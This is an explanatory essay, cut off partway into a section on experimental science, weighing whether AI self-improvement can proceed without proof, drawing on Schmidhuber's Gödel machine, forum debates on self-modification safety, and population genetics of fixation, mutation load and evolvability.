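# Biological evolution and experimental science as precedents for improvement without proof

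## The argument from evolution and science, and what proof would have required

Biological evolution and experimental science both produced long runs of improvement without anyone first proving that a particular change would help. Mutations arise by accident and spread or die out depending on how their carriers fare. Researchers try a drug, an alloy or a theory and keep it if it does well enough in trials. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat these histories as precedents. They argue that if blind mutation could lead from single cells to human brains, a program can perhaps improve itself by trying changes and keeping those that pass tests whose results depend partly on chance. Critics reply that both processes were slow and wasteful and tested changes against the outside world, so we can learn little from them about a fast takeoff of machine intelligence.

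People rarely prove that a change will help before making it. The proof requirement discussed here comes from a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it. Nobody has built a full one, but the design shows what improvement with proof would require.

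### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer running one piece of software with two parts. One part deals with the world: it takes in inputs, acts and collects rewards. It can be quite mediocre to begin with, and any standard learning algorithm will do. The other part is a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms stored in the software itself. The axioms describe:

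- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next;
- the initial contents of that memory, including the software;
- the cost of running each instruction, and which inputs count as reward or punishment;
- the environment, usually as a set of probability distributions that might govern how the world responds;
- the goal, as a utility function u, for example the expected sum of all rewards until the end of the machine's life.

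The list also includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability theory. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since programmers have long known how to write software that prints its own text.

The searcher runs systematically through possible proofs, pairing them with candidate replacement programs. It stops at a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem, which has this form for some moment t₁:

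u(run the replacement at t₁) > u(carry on with the present software at t₁)

Only such a proof can trigger a rewrite. Once the machine has one, it checks that t₁ has not already passed, waits until t₁, and hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers carrying on with the present software, which includes continuing the search and adopting any better replacement it might find later. A proof that switching is better than carrying on therefore also proves that switching now is better than waiting. On this basis, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal", given the utility function and a consistent set of axioms. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one.

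Some of these proofs could be short, because the machine only needs to establish which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If the change takes a negligible fraction of the machine's lifetime, it is worth making, whatever its exact utility.

### Why such proofs are out of reach

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must skip improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts this among the obstacles to self-improving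 software, since "being very intelligent" is such a property. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem is about infinite classes of cases, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in its limited lifetime. That seems right as far as it goes. A question that is undecidable in general can still have easy instances, so the logical limits rule out some improvements but not others.

The time the search takes is a more practical problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-generating program a share of the running time equal to its prior probability, and long programs have tiny probabilities. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions and the shortest program that generates the wanted proof is fifty instructions long. Its share is then 1 in 10⁵⁰. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10³² seconds to give that program a single step, and the universe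 is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Schmidhuber points out that the machine may find proofs that let it speed up its own searcher, but it has to find those proofs with the slow searcher first.

The worst difficulty is that nobody has the axioms a proof would need. A chip can be described formally, and Schmidhuber writes out a sample axiom for how a 64-bit instruction pointer advances. But he concedes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to settle for theorems that hold with some probability. The environment is much harder to describe. To prove that a small, ordinary change, such as a new learning-rate schedule, improves a language model, one would need axioms about what the training text contains, how a network with billions of parameters responds to it, and what people will ask of the finished model. No such theory exists, so researchers train the model and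 see whether the change helped.

The goal is not easy to formalise either. Yampolskiy observes that a change to a general-purpose system usually improves it in one area and worsens it in another, and asks how one should rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. A Gödel machine's utility function u must contain the answer before the machine starts. For reasons like these, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate of improvement instead of a formal proof for learning systems that people evaluate through noisy observations.

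Schmidhuber was not very troubled by cases where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, because there, he wrote, "humans cannot do much either". The history of science seems to contradict this, since humans have done a great deal without such proofs. Schmidhuber's own earlier work also did without them. He and his colleagues built learners that modified themselves freely and periodically undid any modification that had not been followed by a faster intake of reward. These learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. Schmidhuber regarded the method as theoretically much weaker than a Gödel machine, and it is, but unlike the Gödel machine, it had been implemented and tested.

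### Keeping changes without a proof

Any process that improves by making changes needs an acceptance rule, which determines whether a proposed change is kept. A Gödel machine keeps a rewrite if it finds a proof that the rewrite is beneficial. A drug regulator's rule might be a threshold in a clinical trial. Natural selection also has a rule, though nobody applies it. A mutation stays if its carriers keep leaving descendants.

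A false acceptance is keeping a change that is neutral or harmful. The strict Gödel machine makes no false acceptances as long as its axioms are true, but it rejects every improvement that it cannot prove. A rule based on noisy tests accepts some bad changes (natural selection does so at a rate that population geneticists can calculate) and can also accept good changes that nobody understands. A stricter test reduces false acceptances, but it rejects more real improvements or takes longer to run. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues measure the wrong changes committed, the good changes missed, and the resources used for checking.

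Builders of self-modifying AI now mostly rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that edits its own code and keeps an archive of the variants, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses benchmark evaluation "in place of requiring a proof", according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements, or, as Yampolskiy puts it, the system "gets better at getting better". A program that gains one point a week forever by a fixed method is improving, but not recursively. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that has fully automated its own improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies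 it not only to a single program rewriting itself but also to a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the next 3%, and after a few more rounds it could get no faster.

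### The argument from precedent

The comparison with evolution is about as old as the idea of the explosion. Yampolskiy quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicting in 1966 that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". It is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists three ways in which AI could recursively improve (better code and designs, better data, and division of labour among many agents) and maps them onto the evolutionary processes thought to have raised human intelligence. Spelled out, the argument from precedent has four premises:

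1. Natural selection and experimental science produced improvements although nobody had first proved that the changes were improvements.
2. In both cases the acceptance rule was a noisy test.
3. The improvement was sustained and open-ended: it went on yielding new and better results with no ceiling in sight.
4. Whatever made this work is also available to an AI system that changes itself.

People draw three conclusions of very different strength from this. One is that sustained improvement does not require proof. Another is that testing is enough for an AI system to keep improving itself. The strongest is that testing is enough for an intelligence explosion.

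One long run of improvement without proof is enough to show that proof is not necessary. For this argument, it does not matter how the changes were kept or whether an AI could copy the method. One objection comes from Yampolskiy, who lists Löb's theorem, along with Rice's theorem, as an obstacle to recursive self-improvement. Roughly, Löb's theorem means that a consistent formal system cannot assert that everything it proves is true, which is a problem for a machine that must trust its successor's proofs. But this is an obstacle only for a system that has to prove things about its successor, and evolution produced improvements without proving anything.

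Yampolskiy also sketches a direct proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He reasons that if a program can change itself into one that solves a harder problem, it was capable of solving that problem all along, so it has not improved. The proof works only by stretching "capable" to cover everything a system might ever become. By that standard, the scholars of 1500 were already capable of building a transistor, since their successors built one by modifying what they had inherited.

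The claim that testing is sufficient needs much more support than the fact that improvement has happened with tests. Evolution also had enormous numbers of organisms, a steady supply of mutations, a few billion years, and an environment that determined which organisms survived regardless of their preferences. Science had instruments, rival laboratories, and a natural world that did not conform to wrong theories. Testing may have been enough on its own, or it may have worked only in combination with these other conditions. Using these precedents to argue that tests are enough for an AI system therefore assumes that the system would have the other conditions too, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that gains on a benchmark do not by themselves establish improvement outside the range of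 tasks the benchmark covers.

Even if testing is enough for an AI system to go on improving, an explosion does not follow. A toy model makes the gap visible. Let A be a system's capability and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = c·A^φ

where c sets the basic speed and φ measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. With φ = 0 the system improves at a constant rate for ever. There is no ceiling, so the improvement is sustained and open-ended, and yet it never speeds up. With φ = 1 growth is exponential. Only with φ above 1 does capability go to infinity in a finite time, which is how *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines an intelligence explosion. Starting from A = 1, that happens after 1/(c(φ − 1)) units of time, so c matters as well: with φ = 2 and c equal to one per billion years, the explosion is a billion years off.

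A precedent for open-ended improvement is thus compatible with all of these cases. The case for a fast explosion needs separate arguments that gains compound strongly enough and that trials are quick. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

### Possible, or safe?

An early thread on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, contains a short version of the argument. It began with a conference talk whose speaker, according to one attendee, claimed that the only safe AI would be one built on a consistent logic, so that people could verify what it would not do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety writer who founded the forum, thought "the only" went too far. But he added that he would be "pretty doubtful" of any humans who attempted recursive self-modification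 without a logical proof of correctness to start with.

Scott Jackisch quoted this remark and answered that humans do it all the time. People change their brains and muscles by practising a sport, scientists develop gene therapies, and the species modifies itself through evolution, where "correctness" just means survival. He joked that he would like to see the proofs because they might help with dating. He conceded that human learning is far less explosive than he expected self-modifying AI to be.

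Another commenter objected that practising football is not recursive, because it improves the player's football but not the player's ability to improve. A gene therapy that made a scientist cleverer, and so better at devising the next gene therapy, would qualify, but nobody has one. The commenter readily conceded the main point, that recursive self-modification is possible without a proof of correctness, but called it "irresponsibly dangerous", especially for an alien kind of mind improving far faster than a person could.

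So the two were hardly disagreeing. Jackisch was discussing whether a process without proofs can produce improvement, and the precedents are good evidence that it can. The reply was about whether anyone should run such a process when one bad change could be a catastrophe. Evolution's record is not reassuring about that risk. The extinction of a lineage is a disaster for that lineage but has little effect on the history of life as a whole, which is what the argument from precedent draws on.

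*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing a paper by Yudkowsky and his colleague Herreshoff, gives a more precise reason for wanting something like proof. Suppose each self-modification carries an independent chance of catastrophic failure, which testing reduces to one in a thousand. The system then has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe through a thousand modifications, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance through ten thousand. A proof can also fail if its axioms are false, but that risk doesn't recur with each modification.

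This case for proof focuses on changes that could cause catastrophic failure, such as those to the code that represents the system's goals, and on the early stages, when the system is modified inside the predictable environment of a computer chip. It does not require a proof that each change makes the system more capable. The focus on chips avoids some of the trouble over axioms, because a chip is the part of the world that people can describe formally, but other difficulties with axioms remain. The post also says that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and the paper leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which self-modifications to approve.

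## Natural selection as an unreliable test of improvement

Natural selection is a good test case for improvement without proof because population geneticists can calculate how often it goes wrong. If they know a mutation's effect, they can work out how likely it is to spread to the whole population rather than disappear. Nearly all beneficial mutations disappear, and under plausible assumptions most of the mutations that spread are not improvements.

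### The fate of a new mutation

An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave, usually relative to the rest of its population. The selection coefficient s measures how much a mutation changes fitness. If s = 0.01, each copy of the mutated gene gives its carrier 1% more offspring on average, and if s = −0.01, 1% fewer. Humans and most other animals are diploid, with two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies, and a new mutation starts in just one of them. The number of mutated copies then rises and falls over the generations until the mutation either disappears or reaches fixation, meaning that every copy of the gene in the population has it.

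Gene frequencies change partly through selection and partly through genetic drift, the effect of chance on which gene copies are passed on. An animal with slightly better eyesight can still drown, and a parent passes only one of its two copies of a gene to each child. Suppose each copy leaves a Poisson-distributed number of copies in the next generation, averaging 1 for a neutral mutation and 1.01 for a beneficial mutation with s = 0.01. The chance of leaving no copies is 36.8% for the neutral mutation and 36.4% for the beneficial one, so a single generation barely distinguishes them.

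Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated what happens over all the generations together. Let x be the fraction of gene copies that carry the mutation. In one generation, selection moves x by s·x(1 − x) on average, and drift adds a random change with variance x(1 − x)/(2N). Treating x as a continuous quantity subject to both, Kimura solved for the chance that a mutation starting at frequency p eventually takes over:

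u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A brand-new mutation has p = 1/(2N), so its chance of fixation is

U = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

This version assumes random mating and an s that stays the same. If s is positive and small and N is large, U is about 2s, a result that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had reached in 1927. As s approaches zero, U approaches 1/(2N), because each of the 2N copies then has the same chance of being the one whose descendants take over. Here are some values:

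| Effect of the mutation | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.01 | 1.98% | 1.98% | 1.98% |
| s = 0 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| s = −0.0001 | 0.041% | 0.00037% | practically zero |

The top row shows that about 98 in every 100 mutations with a 1% advantage disappear, and that a larger population doesn't improve their odds. A mutation mostly succeeds or fails while it is still rare and depends on the luck of a few carriers, whose chances are about the same among a thousand animals as among a hundred thousand. A larger population does produce more mutations, so the same beneficial change can arise again, but on average it has to arise about fifty times before it becomes established.

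In the bottom row, by contrast, population size makes a large difference. A mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in ten thousand has 81% of a neutral mutation's chance of fixation when N = 1,000, but about 7.5% when N = 10,000. A larger population therefore reduces false acceptances of harmful changes without changing the rate of missed improvements.

Selection can also miss an improvement when the mutation is recessive, because the benefit appears only in individuals with two copies. The geneticist Sewall Wright estimated the chance of fixation for such a mutation at about 1.1·√(s/2N), which Kimura found to be very close to his own result. With s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, that is roughly 0.08%, about 1/25 of the 1.98% in the table.

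### How many of the accepted changes are improvements

The fixation formula gives the chance that one particular mutation takes over. To find out what share of accepted changes are improvements, one also needs to know what kinds of mutation turn up. Nobody knows the exact mixture for a wild species, so the following is an assumption. Take 10,000 new mutations in a population of N = 10,000. One is beneficial with s = 0.01, 3,000 are neutral, and the remaining 6,999 are lethal or nearly so. The expected numbers of fixations are:

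- beneficial: 1 × 0.0198 = 0.0198
- neutral: 3,000 × 0.00005 = 0.15
- lethal or nearly so: practically 0

About 12% of the expected fixations (0.0198 of 0.1698) are improvements, so by that count the other 88% are false acceptances. With the same mixture, improvements make up about 1% of fixations when N = 1,000 and about 57% when N = 100,000.

Still, 12% is a large increase from the 0.01% of mutations that were improvements before selection. The false acceptances in this example are also all neutral, so they do no harm. There is good reason to think that neutral changes are common in nature. Kimura later proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which holds that most of the genetic variation within species and most of the fixed differences between species are neutral. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, one of his reasons was that there was too much variation for selection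 to account for.

The example leaves out slightly harmful mutations, which are the ones selection fails to remove. Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta made them the centre of her nearly neutral theory in the 1970s. Whether selection or drift controls a mutation depends on the product of s and the effective population size Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one, and is usually well below the head count. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives the usual rule of thumb that selection decides when the size of Nₑs, whether positive or negative, is far above 10, and that the mutation behaves as though it were neutral when it is far below 1. Ohta argued that many mutations fall in between, and that small populations should accumulate damage because a random change is more likely to do harm than good. Biologists can test this in endosymbionts,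 bacteria that live inside the cells of a host. These bacteria have small effective populations, and drastic changes to their proteins are more common across the whole genome, as the theory predicts.

### Population size as the number of trials

Treating selection as a repeated experiment, in which each gene copy in each generation is a trial, helps explain Ohta's threshold. Suppose that half the gene copies in a population of 10,000 carry a mutation with s = 0.01. Selection raises the frequency by 0.0025 in one generation, and drift moves it by about 0.0035 in a random direction, so the result of a single generation is mostly noise. But because selection pushes in the same direction every generation, its effect over t generations grows in proportion to t, while the random movement grows only in proportion to √t. Selection's effect overtakes the noise after about 2/(Ns²) generations, which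 is two generations for s = 0.01.

When s = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, evidence of a mutation's effect takes 2/(Ns²), or 20,000, generations to become clear. Drift alone usually carries a mutation from 50% to either loss or fixation in about 2.8N generations, which is 28,000 here, so the evidence comes too late to be much use. For it to come in time, 2/(Ns²) must be smaller than 2.8N, so Ns must be greater than about 0.85. Selection in a population of ten thousand therefore can't reliably separate a neutral mutation from one whose effect is much smaller than one in ten thousand.

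The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch has used this limit to explain why organisms make as many copying errors as they do. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection should push mutation rates down towards zero. Under the drift-barrier hypothesis, they stop falling when a further reduction would give too small an advantage for selection to act on.

That advantage is small. A mutator allele, for example, is a version of a gene that raises the mutation rate. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes Lynch's estimate that in a sexual species, selection acts against such an allele only through the extra mutations it causes in a single generation. Most of these mutations arise on other chromosomes, and within a few generations they and the mutator end up in different individuals. If the mutator causes one additional harmful mutation per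 hundred births, and each reduces fitness by 0.1%, its selection coefficient, s, is about −0.00001. In a population of 10,000, its chance of fixation is 81% of a neutral allele's, and in a population of a million it is practically zero.

If this is right, species with large populations should have low mutation rates, and broadly they do. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, used direct estimates for 14 species of bacteria and eukaryotes and found that the rate of small insertions and deletions falls as effective population size rises. For mutations in general, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* reports that rates per base pair differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between vertebrates and single-celled eukaryotes, which have huge populations. Species also seem able to copy DNA more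 accurately than they normally do, which makes it less likely that their mutation rates are already as low as they can get, a rival explanation. In the experiment in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, populations from which researchers had deleted one DNA repair system evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

The evidence is weaker among more closely related species. The review of mutation rates in animals finds it unclear whether the hypothesis explains the differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose population sizes vary much less. The Atlantic herring has an enormous population and an unusually low mutation rate, 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ compared with 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ for some cichlid fish with smaller populations. But *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* points out that herring numbers have fluctuated and that living in cold water may also slow mutation.

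A more serious objection comes from *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, which compares observed mutation rates with estimates of where the drift barrier should lie. The observed rate is higher in every species examined, by a factor of more than 3,000 in baker's yeast, about 2,000 in the gut bacterium *E. coli* and about 130 in fruit flies. If those estimates are even roughly right, something other than drift keeps mutation rates from falling further. This is a problem for the drift barrier as a theory of mutation rates, but it matters less for the reliability of selection in general, because Kimura's formula limits what selection can detect whatever the reason for a species' mutation rate.

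Larger populations don't reduce another kind of noise. Kimura also considered mutations whose s changes at random from one generation to the next, for instance with the harshness of the winter. All the carriers experience the same winter, so adding carriers doesn't average the noise away, just as repeating a biased test doesn't remove its bias. In his example, a mutation whose average advantage is a tenth of the variance of s has about a 3% chance of fixation, even after reaching a frequency of 1% in a very large population.

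### How a population can improve while accepting mostly harmful changes

Each person is born with between 2 and 10 new harmful mutations, according to estimates in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025). Selection can't remove all of them, and some of the milder ones inevitably spread to the whole population. Geneticists call the resulting slow decay Ohta's ratchet. To learn how a species survives it, Matheson and colleagues simulated a sexually reproducing population of 20,000 with human-like chromosomes and mutation rates.

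In a representative run of 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful mutations became fixed and only 6,387 beneficial ones. Nearly 90% of the fixed mutations that affected fitness were therefore harmful, yet the population's fitness rose. The average beneficial fixation raised fitness by 0.42%, while the average harmful one lowered it by 0.0039%, about a hundred times less. Selection is good at stopping very harmful mutations but poor at stopping slightly harmful ones, and a lineage can still improve despite many of these if it occasionally gains a highly beneficial one.

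Some gains make up for many losses at once. For example, many proteins accumulate small defects that make them fold badly, and an improvement to a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold, can compensate for many of these defects. Matheson and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to the high rate of harmful mutation, whereas Lynch's theory attributes it to small population size.

In these simulations, the need to compensate for false acceptances still slowed adaptation to a changing environment by about 13% when each individual had 2 new harmful mutations, and by about 55% when there were 10. Beneficial mutations need an average effect of very roughly 0.1% to 0.3% for the population to maintain its fitness. Matheson and colleagues think that entirely plausible, but the true value is highly uncertain. Unexpectedly, raising the rates of both harmful and beneficial mutation by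 10% cut the time the population took to gain 10% in fitness from 151 generations to 127.

Counting every beneficial mutation as progress also overstates how much a population has improved, because some of these mutations only restore something that drift had earlier destroyed. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* estimates that such mutations make up about a sixth to a quarter of all beneficial mutations, depending on the population, in six populations of goats.

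However, a few false acceptances turn out to be useful. Kimura's formula assumes that nothing else changes in the mutant lineage before the mutation is fixed or lost. But a carrier of a slightly harmful mutation can acquire a second mutation that makes the combination better than the original. *From Bad to Good*, a simulation study of harmful mutations that became fixed, uses the formula to estimate how many would have become fixed through drift alone, and examines these reversals as another route to fixation. A Gödel machine could make the harmful first change only if it found a proof that also covered the second.

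### Muller's ratchet and the error threshold

Whether errors add up to a decline depends on what can undo them. In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller described how harmful mutations can build up in species that reproduce without sex. Offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful mutations and may add new ones. The group with the fewest mutations can be lost by chance, if its members all die without offspring or all their offspring have a new mutation. It can then return only if a mutation exactly reverses an earlier one, which is rare. The group with the next fewest mutations is now the best, and eventually it is lost in the same way.

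The danger depends on how many individuals are in the best class. If each birth adds U harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s, then a population in which mutation and selection balance has about N·e^(−U/s) individuals with no harmful mutations. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, this is 45 individuals in a population of a million, and four or five in a population of a hundred thousand, few enough that chance can easily eliminate them all. Milder mutations increase the danger because they make the best class smaller. With s = 0.001, the expected number of individuals with no harmful mutations in a population of a million is around 10⁻³⁸.

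*Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* gives a reason to doubt that selection on the proteins of certain human gut bacteria mostly removes harmful changes. If it did, the data would imply that about 90% of protein-altering mutations are harmful, each reducing fitness by about 0.0035%. A finite population with that many weakly harmful mutations would quickly decline in fitness, because the members carrying the fewest could die out by chance. The paper argues instead that many mutations were beneficial and later reversed.

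Schmidhuber's early self-modifying learners periodically undid changes that hadn't helped. An asexual lineage has no equivalent step, because bacteria, unlike a programmer with a backup, have no stored copy of the good version.

Another limit applies even to an infinite population, where there is no drift and the fittest type always has its expected number of offspring. The biochemist Manfred Eigen identified it in 1971 while thinking about the first self-copying molecules. Suppose that one sequence of L letters reproduces σ times as fast as all the others, and that each letter is copied wrongly with probability u. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is about e^(−uL). The best sequence can persist only if it produces perfect copies of itself faster than the others multiply:

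σ·e^(−uL) > 1, or L < ln(σ)/u

If the best sequence reproduces twice as fast as the others and one letter in 10,000 is miscopied, the longest sequence that selection can maintain has about 6,900 letters. At 10,000 letters, only 37% of copies are perfect, so the best sequence produces about 0.74 perfect copies of itself for every copy that another sequence produces. Its share of the population shrinks, and the population ends up as a mix of mutants.

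A process that corrupts its best version faster than its test can weed out the corrupted copies will lose that version, however good the test is. For a given copying accuracy, this limits how long a genetic sequence can be, and the limit is known as the error threshold. Stronger selection does little to raise it. If the best sequence replicated a thousand times as fast as the others instead of twice as fast, it could be about ten times longer, but copying ten times more accurately would have the same effect. The sharp cut-off depends on Eigen's assumption that all the other sequences are equally bad. When fitness falls off gradually, the decline can be gradual too.

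### What sexual recombination repairs

Sexual reproduction mostly prevents Muller's ratchet. Suppose one parent has a harmful mutation on one of its two copies of chromosome 3, and the other parent has one on one of its two copies of chromosome 7. Each child has a one-in-two chance of avoiding each mutation, so on average a quarter of the children have neither. A population can therefore produce mutation-free individuals again even after every individual carries a harmful mutation, as long as an undamaged copy of each gene survives somewhere in the population.

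Recombination also makes selection a more reliable test. Selection acts on whole organisms, so in an asexual species a beneficial mutation that arises in a poor genome is usually lost with it, and beneficial mutations in different lineages compete. Recombination puts each mutation into many different genomes, so its average success depends more on its own effect. In the simulations by Matheson and colleagues, having fewer than ten chromosomes (and so less recombination) slowed adaptation substantially, but adding more to the human 23 pairs made little difference.

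But once a harmful mutation is fixed, recombination has no good copy left to swap in, which is why Ohta's ratchet kept operating in a simulated population that reproduced sexually. Sex also doesn't make copying more accurate, and it is partly responsible for the drift barrier on mutation rates, because recombination can separate a mutator allele from the harmful mutations it has caused.

### Which functions selection can find

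Whether selection keeps a good mutation when one arises is a separate question from whether a good mutation will be available at each step toward something complicated. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a theory of the second question, treating evolution as a restricted form of machine learning. He calls a type of mechanism "evolvable" if selection can reach it with a realistic amount of resources. Biologists more often use "evolvability" to mean a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

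In the model in Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, an organism has to respond to conditions described by n inputs, each either on or off. The inputs might be the presence or absence of n proteins, and the response might be to produce another protein or not. An ideal function f gives the best response for every combination of inputs. The genome encodes some other function r. The organism gains a point whenever r agrees with f and loses one whenever it doesn't, and its performance is the average over the conditions that it meets. One step of evolution then works like this:

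1. The current genome produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant has a limited number of experiences, drawn at random, and gets an average score.
3. A mutant counts as beneficial if its score beats the current one by at least a tolerance t, and as neutral if it falls short by no more than t.
4. If there are beneficial mutants, one of them, picked at random, replaces the current genome. Otherwise one of the neutral ones does.

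This fully specifies a noisy acceptance rule, which can accept a slightly harmful change. A class of functions is evolvable if, for every ideal function in the class and from any starting point, this process almost certainly gets within a small error ε of the ideal. The numbers of mutants, experiences and generations must all be polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of n and 1/ε. This rules out exponential growth, where each additional input might double the work.

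Valiant proved that selection can find monotone conjunctions, which are rules of the form "respond if inputs 1 and 4 are both on", when all combinations of inputs are equally common. Mutations add an input to the rule, remove one or swap one for another, which gives about n² possible mutants when there are n inputs. If the rule is short and not yet good enough, some mutation always improves it by enough to detect with a moderately sized sample. A rule that starts too long first sheds inputs through neutral mutations, some of which may make it very slightly worse.

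Evolution can take an indirect route to an ideal rule. Suppose the ideal rule is to respond only when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and the organism starts by always responding. It is wrong in 7 cases out of 8. A mutation that makes it respond only when input 4 is on, which is irrelevant to the ideal rule, reduces its errors to half of all cases because it now responds less often. Selection rightly accepts this mutation, but later has to remove it to reach the ideal rule.

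Valiant's proof uses on the order of (n/ε)⁶ experiences per test, which is more than "moderately sized" suggests. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that is a trillion, before multiplying by any constants. The experiences can be spread over a whole population, and a cleverer proof might need fewer, but a process that takes polynomial time can still be slow.

Selection can't find parity functions, which respond when an odd number of inputs in a particular set are on. If the organism's current set is wrong by even one input, and all combinations of inputs are equally common, its responses match the ideal ones exactly half the time. A set that is almost right therefore scores the same as one that is completely wrong, so selection can't reach the right set through gradual improvements. With 50 inputs, there are about 10¹⁵ sets to try. A computer can learn a parity function from a modest number of examples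 because each example gives it an equation to solve, but selection can't use this method because it works only with the total score, not the individual examples.

Vitaly Feldman, another computer scientist, turned this observation into an exact description of Valiant's model. He considered a learner that never sees an example and can only propose a function and ask how strongly it correlates with the right answers, a question called a correlational statistical query. The reply can be off by some margin. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2011) summarises his earlier result that selection can reach exactly the functions that such a learner can learn in polynomial time. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that this remains true when the ideal function slowly changes. The equivalence is the best formal support for the idea that a noisy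 test is good enough, since moderate errors in the replies don't stop the learner. It also means that selection can't find anything that such a learner can't work out from total scores.

Some of those limits are surprisingly tight when evolution must handle any distribution of conditions, not only one in which all combinations are equally common. The table below includes two more classes: decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules, and linear threshold functions, which respond if the weighted sum of their inputs is large enough.

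| Functions | Conditions | Score | Can selection reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions | all combinations equally common | right or wrong | yes (Valiant) |
| Parity functions | all combinations equally common | right or wrong | no (Valiant) |
| Conjunctions | any distribution | right or wrong | no (Feldman) |
| Decision lists, linear thresholds | any distribution | right or wrong | no (Feldman) |
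| Conjunctions | any distribution | squared error | yes (Feldman) |
| Linear thresholds with a clear margin | any distribution | squared error | yes (Feldman) |

Kanade (2011) notes in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* that decision lists and linear thresholds are not even weakly evolvable, so selection is not guaranteed to do noticeably better on them than a coin toss.

The last two rows of the table show that the kind of score matters a great deal. With squared error, the organism can give a response anywhere between fully off and fully on, and the score penalizes large mistakes disproportionately more than small ones. Feldman thinks graded responses are often the more realistic assumption, because cells produce most proteins in varying amounts. An unreliable test is sufficient partly because this score gives partial credit, which lets selection reach linear thresholds in small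 steps without ever accepting a decline in performance, provided that no condition lies too close to the borderline between responding and not responding.

Valiant's theory leaves out a good deal of biology. Only one genome survives each generation, so the theory can include a varied population and recombination only by treating the whole population's genes as a single long genome. Mutations whose effects are smaller than the tolerance count as neutral, although they drive Ohta's ratchet. The theory also takes the ideal function as given. Valiant explains very complex organisms by proposing that evolution proceeds in many stages. Once some simple rules have evolved, their outputs can serve as inputs to the next layer, and there is no limit to the complexity that can build up "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". The theory doesn't explain where the next useful target comes from,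 which Valiant attributes to a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and what earlier stages happened to produce.

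## Experimental science as an unreliable test of improvement

Scientists also keep changes that pass noisy tests, and some of those changes are mistakes. Nobody can calculate how often this happens as neatly as Kimura could for mutations, but researchers have repeated many published studies, and in the social sciences roughly half of the results did not replicate. Science has still improved enormously. Unlike mutations, however, hypotheses come from people who have reasons for proposing them, so how far this supports the argument from precedent depends partly on where scientists get the ideas they test.

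### Science as a selection process

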